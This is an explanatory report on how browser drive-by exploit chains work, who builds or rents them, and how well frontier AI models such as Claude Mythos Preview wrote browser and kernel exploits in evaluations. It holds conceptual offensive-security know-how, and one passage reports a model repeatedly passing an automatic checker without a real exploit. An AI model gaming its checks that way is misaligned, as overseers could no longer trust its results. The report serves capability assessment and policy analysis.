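# Can frontier AI models match elite state hackers at compromising computers through web pages, and what does that change between states?

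## How can loading a web page give an attacker control of a computer?

Are the most capable AI models as good as the best state hacking teams at breaking into computers through web pages? If so, what does that change between states?

A drive-by exploit is an attack that runs when a web page loads, without the victim clicking, downloading or approving anything. The victim sees an ordinary site, or a loading screen for a few seconds, while the attacker's program starts on the computer. For years, the only groups that could do this to a fully updated computer were a few states and the commercial spyware vendors, companies that sell governments hacking tools, often with the exploits included. In 2026, AI models began to write such exploits. That year, at least four espionage groups used BlueMoon, a browser exploit kit that shows signs of AI help, according to *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026), an account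 of the attacks by the security company Proofpoint.

When a user opens a web page, the browser downloads code from a server the user may never have heard of and runs it immediately, without asking. This code has far less freedom than an installed program. It can draw in its own window and exchange data with servers, but it cannot open the user's documents or install anything. A drive-by exploit has to break out of these restrictions, which browser makers have built in several layers because they expect any one layer to fail eventually.

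### Flaws, fixes and the gap between them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because making a program misbehave in a way that helps an attacker is often much harder than noticing that it misbehaves.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before users have a fix. An n-day is public and has a fix, but attackers can still exploit it on machines whose owners have not updated. The patch gap falls between the two and is the time from when a fix appears in public source code to when it reaches users.

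Google builds its Chrome browser from Chromium, a project whose code anyone can read. When a developer fixes a security flaw there, the fix is public at once, but users get it only after testing, merging and shipping. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and write an exploit for browsers that still have the flaw. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) advises Chrome's developers not to try disguising a fix, because attackers will work around the disguise.

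Google has been shortening the patch gap. It averaged 35 days before 2020, according to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023). Fortnightly updates cut that to about 15 days, and Google expected the weekly updates it announced in 2023 to deliver fixes another three and a half days sooner on average. In September 2026 Chrome also began to issue full versions every two weeks instead of every four. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives the patch gap as one reason for the change. Some fixes still take longer than average, and the fix for one of the BlueMoon flaws was public for nearly four weeks before it shipped.

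Ressler calls an attack in that window n-day exploitation, while Proofpoint calls it a "patch-gap" zero-day. Both terms are reasonable, since the attacker is working from a known flaw and the victim has no fix to install. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-day attacks, defines a zero-day as a flaw exploited before a patch was publicly available, which leaves open whether a repair in public source code counts as a patch. This report calls a flaw a zero-day if users could not yet install a fix when it was exploited, even if the flaw was already public. Under this definition, "zero-day" alone doesn't indicate how hard the attacker's work was, because an attacker who derives an exploit from a published repair doesn't have to search for the flaw.

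### The layers a hostile page must pass

A browser's JavaScript engine runs a page's program code. Chrome's engine is called V8. The engine should let a page handle its own objects (numbers, lists, bits of text) but never touch raw memory. To run quickly, engines translate a page's code into machine instructions while the page is running and leave out safety checks that look redundant but are sometimes needed.

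In April 2024 the V8 team illustrated the problem with an invented, much simplified bug. A routine goes through a list, replacing each item. One step can run the page's own code, and that code shortens the list before the routine finishes. The routine then writes past the new end, into memory that no longer belongs to the list. The routine looks fine when read line by line, but a skilled attacker can often use a bug like this to read and change memory at will.

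Every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in the process that handles web pages, and 60% of the flaws used for this first step were in V8. Rewriting V8 in a safer programming language would only partly help, because roughly half of the V8 flaws that attackers used were in its compilers, which produce machine instructions. A compiler with a logical error can produce unsafe instructions whatever language it is written in. Giving up the compilers and using a safe language for the rest would slow heavy computation by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more. The engineers therefore settled for containing the damage from flaws, which the abstract of the conference talk *The V8 Sandbox* (2026) describes as a move from "compiler correctness to runtime containment".

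A sandbox is a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Chrome has two, one inside the other. The inner one belongs to the engine and limits the damage that corrupted memory can do. Programs find things in memory through pointers, which are numbers that stand for addresses, and an attacker who can overwrite a pointer can aim it anywhere in the process. The V8 team therefore removed full addresses from the region that holds a page's objects. The objects instead store either distances from the start of the region, which are too small to reach beyond it, or entry numbers in a protected table. An attacker who overwrites one of these values can only redirect it to another place in the region or another entry in the table.

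The design assumes that the attacker can already read and write everything inside the region, so getting out requires another vulnerability. In 2024 the V8 team still called the barrier something like a beta version, with issues to resolve before it would be a strong boundary. Encouragingly, nearly all the holes found in the barrier until then were simple mistakes that existing tools can catch, such as a missing length check, unlike most flaws in the engine itself.

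An attacker who gets through both the engine and its inner sandbox controls one process, a running program with its own share of memory, but that process has almost no rights. Chrome divides itself into a supervisor, which the Chromium developers call the broker, and renderers, the processes that handle page code. Renderers run at the strictest settings Windows offers, and the developers say it is "near impossible" to find an existing file or other resource that Windows would open for them. A renderer has to request whatever it needs from the broker, which checks the request against a fixed policy. Firefox follows the same design. This outer barrier, called the process sandbox, stops a hijacked renderer from reading the user's files or leaving a program on the disk.

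All of this runs on the operating system's kernel, the core program that allocates memory, opens files and controls what each program may do. The process sandbox depends on the kernel to enforce its rules. A renderer can still call the kernel directly, and the Chromium developers concede that there is no practical way to prevent this on Windows. A kernel flaw can therefore give a hijacked renderer rights it was never granted, which is called privilege escalation. This lets the attacker escape the process sandbox through the kernel, as BlueMoon did, and can also give the attacker more power over the machine than its user has.

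An attack may need fewer exploits than there are layers of defence, because one kernel exploit may get past two layers. Samuel Groß of Google says in his slides *Sandboxing V8* that an attack on Chrome usually needs at least a flaw in V8, an escape from V8's sandbox and an escape from Chrome's sandbox. An attack that uses several exploits in sequence to get past successive layers is called an exploit chain.

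The last step, escaping the browser's sandbox, has lately depended on the platform. Charrier and colleagues found that all the browser sandbox escapes they examined from 2025 exploited parts of the particular operating system or hardware underneath, rather than a general weakness in the sandbox. On some Android phones, for instance, attackers went from the renderer into Chrome's graphics process through the graphics chip's software, then used a third flaw to attack the chip's driver.

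A single flaw can be enough to give an attacker access when software lacks layers of defense. Charrier and colleagues describe an image-reading service on Samsung phones that ran without a sandbox of its own, so one memory flaw exposed every photo and video on the phone. Browsers are harder to compromise because their makers designed them to limit the damage from a first flaw.

The same dependence means that fixing one flaw can disable a whole chain. In March 2025, the Russian security company Kaspersky detected an exploit that escaped Chrome's process sandbox through a logical error in how the sandbox interacts with Windows. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll*, the company never obtained the companion exploit that first got code running in the browser. But once Google fixed the flaw that Kaspersky had reported, the whole chain stopped working.

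### How the odds multiply

A chain succeeds only if every stage does. Take an illustration with invented numbers, three stages that each work 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If an attack has three stages that each work 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 73% of the time. If each stage works 70% of the time, that falls to about 34%. For the whole attack to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would need to work nearly 97% of the time.

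Multiplying the rates assumes that the stages fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same machines, the true success rate is higher than the product. If each 70% stage can be retried once with the same odds, it works 91% of the time, and the chain's success rate rises from 34% to about 75%. But a failed attempt can crash the page, or the whole computer if it was a kernel exploit, and crashes are one way attacks get noticed.

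An exploit works only on particular versions of particular software, so a serious kit first has to identify what the target is running. Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones, identifies the phone's model and software version, then loads the matching exploit, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Even so, Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that it works "with varying levels of reliability" on iPhone software released between 2019 and 2023. BlueMoon's browser exploits worked on the latest Chrome, but its kernel exploit worked only on older versions of Windows. If one target in five ran such a version (another invented number), the 73% chain above would compromise about 15% of targets.

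A "working exploit" may be a single stage or a full chain, and it may work nearly every time on most computers or only occasionally on one computer.

### Bringing the victim to the page

"Drive-by" describes what happens once the page starts to load, while "zero-click" and "one-click" describe how the victim came to load it. A zero-click attack requires the victim to do nothing beyond what they would have done anyway. If the victim has to follow the attacker's link, the attack is one-click. The same exploit can be used in both kinds of attack.

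| Route to the page | What the attacker needs | What the victim does | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed link | An address and a believable pretext | Follows the link | One-click |
| Hacked website | Control of a site the target already uses | Visits it as usual | Zero-click |
| Targeted advertisement | Access to advertising networks and data that identify the target's device | Opens any page or app that shows the advertisement | Zero-click |
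| Tampering with network traffic | A position on the network between the target and the web | Browses as usual | Zero-click |

Email is the cheapest of these methods and lets an attacker target one person. In the ForumTroll attacks, people at Russian media outlets, educational institutions and government bodies received invitations to a scientific forum, each with a personal link that soon stopped working. Clicking the link infected the computer immediately if it opened in Chrome. The BlueMoon groups also sent links by email. But the recipient can decide not to click, and the message stays in the inbox, where an investigator can find it.

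Attackers who hack a website don't have to persuade its visitors to do anything. In July 2025, a suspected Russian espionage group loaded Coruna in an invisible frame on Ukrainian sites for industrial equipment, retail tools, local services and online shopping. But the group had to break into the sites first. An attack placed on a public site also reaches every visitor, including researchers, unless the attackers screen who receives it.

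Attackers can use advertising to target a person as precisely as they can by email, without having to invite that person to a page. Most targeted advertisements are placed through an automatic auction that broadcasts information about the person's device to the bidders. *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, traces infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to this route and, with high confidence, to the spyware vendor Candiru. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) explains that the advertisement carried a small script rather than attack code. The script sent the device's advertising identifier and internet address to a server, which sent back attack code only if the device belonged to a target, so the advertising networks had nothing harmful to detect. The researchers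 recovered the spyware from one device but not the exploit that let it in, so their account of the break-in relies on traffic logs and the attackers' setup.

Tampering with network traffic suits attackers who control part of the network, such as a telephone company or a government that can give one orders. The attacker waits for the target to request an ordinary page, then sends back a false reply that redirects the browser to a hostile page. Encryption has made this harder, because the attacker generally needs an unencrypted request. A state can do this at home through its own carriers, but would have to break into a foreign carrier to do it abroad.

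People use the term "zero-click website exploit" loosely. Some mean only that the victim doesn't have to click anything on the page. ForumTroll qualifies in that sense, although every victim had clicked a link in an email. Others reserve "zero-click" for attacks that need no action from the victim, such as a message that the phone processes before its owner has looked at it. That definition excludes all website attacks, because the victim has to be browsing.

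Most specialists who track spyware seem to call an attack zero-click if the target doesn't have to click or tap anything. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the full Citizen Lab report, which calls infection by a displayed advertisement "a form of zero-click attack". Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* classifies network tampering as zero-click and malicious links as one-click. Charrier and colleagues classify an attack through a booby-trapped WhatsApp image as one-click if the target has to tap the image before the phone downloads it.

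This report calls any attack that runs on page load a drive-by exploit. It is zero-click if the victim was going to load the page anyway and one-click if the attacker's link brought them there. ForumTroll and BlueMoon were one-click drive-by attacks, while the advertisements at Al Jazeera were zero-click. An AI model that writes a perfect browser exploit has therefore not yet produced a zero-click attack, because someone still has to supply the hacked site, the advertising account or the position on the network to deliver it.

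### What an operation needs besides the exploit

The exploit chain gives the attacker brief control of one machine. Before that, someone has to choose a target, find out which device, browser and operating system version the target uses, and then deliver the chain by one of the four routes.

Once inside, the attacker needs an implant, a program that stays on the machine, collects the data the attacker wants and sends it back. The exploit and the implant can come from different sources. Martin (2026), in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, reports that BlueMoon's last step was to pass control to whatever malware each group had supplied.

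The attack also has to stay hidden, so that the implant stays in place and the exploit still works on the next target. Intellexa, a spyware vendor, sends its targets single-use links through encrypted messaging apps to limit how many people see an exploit. The fewer people see it, the harder it is for researchers to capture, as Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* points out. Attackers also often redirect the visitor to a genuine site afterwards so that the link seems legitimate, and at least one BlueMoon group did this. The kit's last step was much clumsier, because it used a standard download tool to fetch a file into a temporary folder and ran it from there, which gave security software several chances to catch it.

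## Which states and companies have this ability, and how did they get it?

Few teams can build an exploit chain that works on a fully updated browser, and some of them work for private companies. Far more governments can use a chain that somebody else built, and many of those governments probably couldn't have written any part of it. The Atlantic wrote in April 2026 that only elite state cells in a very few countries could carry out attacks like these, which is a common view and about half right.

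### Four ways to get an exploit chain

A state can build its own exploit chain if it has people who can find flaws, people who can turn them into reliable exploits, and the means to start again whenever the browser maker fixes something. China has the most visible state effort. Charrier and colleagues found that its espionage groups have used more zero-days than any other state's for nearly a decade. In 2025, one China-linked campaign stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code and internal development documents. With those, a team can look for flaws in software that outsiders see only in finished form.

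North Korea can at least obtain a full browser attack. In August 2024 Microsoft blamed a North Korean group for a drive-by attack on the cryptocurrency industry that combined a zero-day in V8 with a flaw in the Windows kernel. Microsoft did not establish who had written the exploits.

A state can also pay a contractor to write exploits. Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, does this for the US government and a few allies. Governments can also buy from brokers, who get their exploits from independent researchers. A broker's customer still needs a competent team to test the exploit, attach an implant, deliver it and find a replacement when the flaw is fixed.

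Renting the ability from a spyware vendor takes the least skill, because the vendor supplies the exploits, the implant and much of the server software, and the customer mostly chooses whom to attack. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* (2025) identifies eight clusters of servers linked to Candiru, five of them probably still active in mid-2025. Those five include clusters linked to Hungary and Saudi Arabia, and another of the eight is linked to Indonesia. Recorded Future has also found new evidence of Intellexa's Predator spyware in Iraq, which, like Hungary, few people would consider an elite cyber power.

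Vendors may get some of the exploits they rent out from other developers. Charrier and colleagues, for example, call Intellexa a "prolific procurer and user of zero-days". Two vendors with working products may therefore depend on the same few engineers.

### What exploits cost

Brokers advertise what they will pay for exploits, which gives a rough measure of how scarce they are. In January 2019 the American broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an exploit chain that took over a Windows computer through Chrome. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, up to $3.5 million for one in Apple's Safari, and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, made the highest offer of that period in September 2023, up to $20 million for phone exploit chains.

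Software makers pay much less. Google raised its top reward for a Chrome flaw to $250,000 in August 2024, a twelfth of Crowdfense's maximum. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in October 2025 for exploit chains comparable to those spyware vendors use, and bonuses could take the total above $5 million.

The apparent sixfold rise in the price of Chrome exploits over five years may mean that browsers have become harder to break into. It could also reflect a growing number of buyers, or a difference in what the two brokers were asking for. All of these figures are advertised maximums, and brokers have a reason to advertise big numbers. Actual payments can be far lower. A Trenchant manager who sold at least eight stolen exploit components to a Russian broker received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, while his employer put its loss at $35 million.

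Renting costs more than buying one exploit, but it includes replacement exploits. In a leaked proposal published by the Israeli newspaper TheMarker, Candiru asked €16 million for unlimited infection attempts. The customer could monitor only ten devices at a time and had to pay extra to attack people in additional countries. Candiru was later sold for a reported $30 million (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*). That would buy ten Chrome exploits at Crowdfense's top rate, although a US trade blacklisting had presumably lowered the company's price.

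Few governments build their own exploit chains, because people who can do the work are scarce, and so are organisations that can keep them at it for years. Money doesn't explain it, since almost any government can find a few million dollars.

### Candiru at Al Jazeera

The infections at Al Jazeera illustrate how much of an attack a government can outsource. At least three parties were involved: a customer wanted the journalists watched, Candiru supplied the spyware, and the Israeli company Discover-Tech bought the advertisements. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) describes the case as the first public confirmation that spyware of this kind had reached devices through targeted advertising.

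The attackers targeted at least 45 of the broadcaster's devices in 2024 and 2025. That figure counts targets, not confirmed infections, according to EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026), although Smalley and Rijo both write as if all 45 were infected. The attack only required an advertisement to load, and The Hacker News reports that some loaded invisibly in the background.

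The researchers never recovered the exploit, so nobody has established which software versions were vulnerable or whether it was a zero-day or an n-day. The case is strong evidence that Candiru's customers could reach their targets without a click, but we can infer little from it about how good Candiru's exploits were.

Al Jazeera's network logs showed that infected devices each contacted a Discover-Tech server, then a Candiru server that screened the device, then another that controlled the spyware. The broadcaster also recovered a Windows program file whose code used the same distinctive techniques as a Candiru tool that Citizen Lab had analyzed in 2021. Based on this evidence, Citizen Lab names Candiru with high confidence, but it does not name the government behind the operation. Neither Candiru nor Discover-Tech answered the researchers' questions before publication.

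Rijo explains that the evidence about Discover-Tech's wider business is more mixed. The researchers had direct access to the exposed source code of its advertising platform and to nearly four billion bidding records that the company had left open on a server. From these they inferred that the company's main purpose was to help spyware vendors, and that particular users of the platform worked for Candiru and two other firms.

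In four months, Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion chances to show an advertisement, across nearly 200,000 apps and sites. The security company Confiant, which ran a parallel investigation, found signs that Discover-Tech's advertisements had appeared on networks at the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court. The server sent attack code only to chosen devices, so these signs don't show that anyone broke into those networks.

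Measures against these companies have been slow and easy to get around. The United States blacklisted Candiru in 2021, but in 2025 an American investment firm, Integrity Partners, bought its assets and moved them into a new company that the blacklisting does not cover. Google and the trade group IAB Europe listed Discover-Tech as an approved advertising vendor from 2020 until October 2026, when they removed it after Citizen Lab shared its findings.

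### The hijacked analytics script

In November 2026 the French security company Sekoia described a campaign whose attackers seem to have had less need for secret flaws (The Hacker News, *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits*, 2026). Sekoia attributed it to APT29, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers broke into genuine sites, including those of an American chemical-industry association, a far-right European political party and a Bulgarian military publication or organisation. They also built imitations of well-known sites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. From 27 August to 3 September 2026, they tampered with a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that website owners use to study their visitors' behaviour. Sites that load the script run whatever Plerdy sends,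 so the attackers could reach visitors to many sites by breaking into one company. Some of the affected sites were about the army, special forces, missiles and drones.

The attack was zero-click for regular visitors to the genuine sites and one-click for anyone who followed a link to an imitation site. In both cases, a script checked the visitor's device to determine what to send it.

| Device open to attack | What the attackers could take |
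|---|---|
| iPhones running iOS 16.7 | Browser cookies, which can give access to the owner's online accounts |
| iPhones running iOS 18.5 | Messages, call history, contacts, photos, passwords, and WhatsApp and Telegram data |
| Android phones running Chrome 139 to 145, except 143 | Chrome data and Wi-Fi passwords |

All of these were n-day attacks. iOS 18.5 dates from May 2025 and Chrome 145 from February 2026, so the phones at risk had missed months of updates. To steal an iPhone's full contents, the attackers relied on DarkSword, an exploit kit that other groups had already used. The Android malware was not built to stay on the phone.

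Sekoia could not tell whether the attackers were targeting particular people or collecting data from every outdated phone they could reach to sort through later. The choice of sites suggests an interest in the war in Ukraine, which fits a Russian service but doesn't single out APT29. The exploits don't identify the group either, because several groups had the same kit. The Hacker News cautiously writes that APT29 "is said to be behind" the campaign. The attribution is plausible, but it comes from one company and deserves less confidence than the link between Candiru and the file from Al Jazeera.

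### How tools pass from one holder to another

If APT29 ran the campaign, it had probably used other people's exploits before. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. The attackers, whom Google suspected of being APT29, used the same exploits as Intellexa and NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. Google did not learn how the attackers got the exploits.

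An exploit is code that the attacker has to send to the victim, so anyone who records the traffic may be able to keep a copy. A broker can sell the same exploit twice, and an employee can steal it. A capable team can also work backwards from a published fix to an exploit.

DarkSword spread unusually widely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used the chain in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. The chain was valuable because it relied on several zero-days, and competing vendors have little reason to share something like that, so a common supplier or a leak seems more likely than cooperation. TechCrunch reported that someone put a version of the kit on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026, so by the time of the Plerdy attack, a group could get it without good connections.

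Coruna, the iPhone kit from the Ukrainian websites, spread in a similar way. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, in an attack by a customer of a spyware vendor. The suspected Russian espionage group had it by July. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was using the whole kit on fake financial and cryptocurrency sites. The criminals probably wrote none of its 23 exploits, which would have taken a skilled team years to write. The kit did not work on iPhones running software released in 2024 or later.

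Reports have connected Coruna to Trenchant, but some parts of that account are much better supported than others. Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling stolen components to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. The US Treasury later identified the broker as Operation Zero. In March 2026, TechCrunch cited two former L3Harris employees as saying that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna.

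It is reasonable to suspect that Coruna passed from Trenchant to Williams, then to Operation Zero and on to the Russian spies in Ukraine. The theft proves that an American contractor's exploits reached a Russian broker, but no public evidence shows that Coruna was among the things Williams sold. This route also doesn't explain how the spyware vendor's customer got at least part of the kit months before the Russians were first seen with it.

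China's groups seem to share exploits deliberately. Charrier and colleagues find that a growing number of separate groups attack the same flaws soon after disclosure, and conclude that Chinese operators have become better at developing exploits and distributing them among themselves. The groups that shared the BlueMoon kit in 2026 show how widely one browser attack can spread. The number of groups using an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how many could have written it.

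### Who used the zero-days of 2025

Google's yearly review is the best public count of zero-days used in real attacks. It lists 90 for 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, which leaves more than half unattributed.

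Decipher's *Google* (2026) covers 42 zero-days with firm or likely attributions: 18 (43%) to spyware vendors and their customers, 15 (36%) to state espionage groups and nine (21%) to criminals. It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to states. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports 15 firm attributions to vendors and 12 to states, including seven to China.

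The vendors lead by three flaws on either count. A single exploit chain can use three or more flaws, so one vendor having one extra chain could explain the whole lead. The number of flaws is also a poor guide to skill from year to year. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, but it's very unlikely that the country's hackers lost their skill in that time.

The vendors are probably stronger in browser attacks than these totals suggest. Just over half of the zero-day use that Google attributed to state groups targeted security appliances and equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which can be broken into without a victim using a browser. Vendors kept working on phones and browsers because their customers want to watch individual people.

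Fewer than 10% of the 90 flaws on Google's list were in browsers, which means eight at most. Charrier and colleagues think browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's cyber response team, reports that the implants used against mobile phones generally don't survive a restart and leave few traces, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The best attacks are probably the most likely to be missing from Google's list.

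The nine criminal zero-days are weaker evidence of browser skill than they look. One well-known group used its zero-days against Oracle's business software to steal data for extortion, and another exploited a flaw in a program that opens compressed files. But RomCom, a Russian group that does both crime and espionage, had a working zero-day drive-by exploit about eighteen months before The Atlantic's article. It used two zero-days in 2024, and the security company ESET found that they formed a chain through Firefox and Windows which ran as soon as a page loaded. It is unknown whether RomCom wrote the chain or bought it.

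### How many can build, and how many can only buy

There is no reliable public count of the states and companies that build these exploits. The United States and China clearly do, and so does Israel, at least through its companies. Russia is harder to place than its reputation suggests, because in several of the cases above its spies seem to have used exploits that others wrote. That doesn't prove weakness, because even a service with excellent exploits of its own would use old ones where they were good enough, since losing an n-day does it almost no harm.

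A reasonable guess is that five to fifteen states, counting those that depend on domestic contractors, and perhaps ten to twenty private companies can produce a full browser exploit chain against updated software. These estimates could be too low, because the most careful teams never get caught, or too high, because vendors that look independent may be buying from the same suppliers.

States that can buy browser exploits probably outnumber those that can build them by several to one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade, though not all of those tools included browser exploits. Other groups can use leaked exploit kits to attack people who haven't updated their phones.

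The Atlantic's description fits the builders fairly well if it includes companies. The builders are also the right standard for judging an AI model, since a model that can only adapt a published kit offers a government little that it couldn't already rent. But renting has limits. Candiru's proposal restricted the number of devices and the countries it covered, and a customer whose exploit stops working must wait for the vendor to supply another.

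## What have AI models done to browsers in tests?

To match the teams that build exploit chains, an AI model would have to find flaws in an up-to-date browser on its own and use them to get past every layer of defence. Most testers in 2026 set easier tasks. Some supplied the flaw, some switched off a layer of defence, and some stepped in when the model got stuck. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing which of these the testers did.

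Most of the evidence concerns Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, and much of it comes from Anthropic itself. Outsiders have been able to check some of the company's claims but not others, including the most important one.

### Firefox's engine without the browser

Over two weeks in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Anthropic reported to the browser's maker, Mozilla. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to exploit the flaws and reported the results in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*. They gave it a virtual machine, the flaws and an automatic checker, and let it try about 350 times with varying hints about where to look. It produced a working exploit twice.

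The target was a JavaScript shell, a program that developers use to run Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. In the stripped-down version that Anthropic used, a script has no legitimate way to access files. To pass, the exploit had to read a secret file and write a copy of it elsewhere. Anthropic had to tighten the checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass that didn't count as an exploit.

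One of the two exploits used a flaw in a shortcut that Firefox takes when one piece of compiled code calls another. The shortcut failed to check that both pieces expected the same type of data, so one could send an ordinary number and the other would treat it as the address of an object in memory. The model used this to read and write memory at will, and then to run its own code. Ben Asher and colleagues think this flaw may have been unusually easy to exploit, because it required neither a second flaw nor careful arrangement of memory. Five other Claude models, some older and some smaller, wrote no exploits.

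On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and made it available only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model wrote a working exploit 181 times on the same task and gained partial control 29 more times.

Anthropic staff ran 250 trials, five from each of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, according to the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The reported success rate of 72.4% represents 181 trials. In another 11.6%, the model gained partial control, meaning it could steer the crash, and in 16% it made no progress.

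Almost all of the 181 successful trials used the same two flaws, whichever crash they started from. When the staff removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four distinct flaws. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The 72.4% therefore measures how often the model looks through a set of crashes, picks a promising one and exploits it, not the share of Firefox flaws it can exploit. That may be the more useful skill to an attacker, who needs only one good flaw.

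The choice of flaws can distort the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after Anthropic's staff removed the two best flaws. After reading a few of its attempts, they suspect that it had tried those flaws because they looked promising but couldn't finish the exploits, and that without them it worked on flaws it could handle.

The 72.4% also doesn't measure how often a finished exploit works on a victim's computer, which is the kind of rate that multiplies along a chain of exploits. An attacker whose model fails can run it again, and the victim never sees the failed attempts. The attack then depends on whether the one exploit the attacker finally sends works on the victim's version of the browser.

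The model had written the first stage of an exploit chain. Its exploits ran in a JavaScript shell that imitated the process in which Firefox handles web pages but left out the process sandbox and some other protections, as Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote. The exploits could copy a file only because those protections were missing. In a normal copy of Firefox, the attacker would still have needed a way out of the sandbox to control the computer.

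### The web page that reached the kernel

Carlini and colleagues also say that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. They say one result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel as soon as a victim visited it. Unlike in the Firefox test, all the system's defences were supposedly switched on. If so, this was a full drive-by exploit chain, which few teams in the world can build.

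People helped the model with part of this work. According to the report, Mythos Preview found flaws in several browsers that let it read and write memory, and combined them into a first exploit for each browser without human help. The staff write that they then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, this joint work produced a page that could read data belonging to another site, such as the victim's bank. In the other, they joined the first exploit to a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation exploit to produce the page that reached the kernel.

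Other passages in the same report give the model more credit. The introduction describes a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes, and names only Mythos Preview as its author. A later passage lists a browser exploit with a sandbox escape among the things the model wrote "autonomously". These passages may describe the same chain or another one. The account that mentions the staff is more detailed and less flattering to the product, so it is probably safer to rely on for the page that reached the kernel.

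Even that account leaves out who found the flaw in the sandbox, how many hours the staff spent, and whether they suggested a direction or solved a hard problem themselves. These details matter because the team says it has extensive experience with exploits of this type. A model that helps experts build a full chain faster is an important development, but it isn't the same as a model that can build one for anybody who asks.

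There is better evidence that Mythos Preview could write the kernel stage by itself. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. In another test, they gave it a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working privilege escalation exploit for more than half of them. Of the two exploits they describe in detail, one took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

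Those two exploits need a permission that most well-secured machines don't give ordinary users, although the staff say that others of similar difficulty don't need it. A bigger limitation for drive-by attacks is that the exploits start from a program in a user's account, which can make many more kinds of requests to the kernel than a hijacked renderer can. An exploit that works from the account may therefore not work from inside the browser.

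Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network in several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps a simulated computer separate from the real machine and from other simulated computers on it. The flaw let a program inside the simulated computer write to the real machine's memory, but the model couldn't build a working exploit from it.

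The system card reports that outside testers with an early version of Mythos Preview found it good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws or bad settings, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. That sandbox wasn't necessarily a browser's, and the testers thought the model would have done better with a larger budget. Still, the result suggests that escaping a well-built sandbox was harder for the model than breaking an engine, which would fit with the staff having joined in at that stage.

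### Two hashes in place of two exploits

Carlini and colleagues couldn't publish the browser exploits in April because the browser makers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Instead, they published hashes of two documents. A hash function turns any file into a short string, in this case 56 characters long. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. When Anthropic publishes the documents, anyone can run them through the same function. If the strings match, Anthropic must have had those exact documents in April.

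This stops the company from quietly improving its account later, but it doesn't show that the account is true, because no one can tell from a hash what the file contains. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files could be empty.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported by the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August 2026. On 17 July, Anthropic's page still showed both browser hashes without links to the documents. The company wasn't late yet, but more than three months after the announcement, nobody outside it could examine either exploit.

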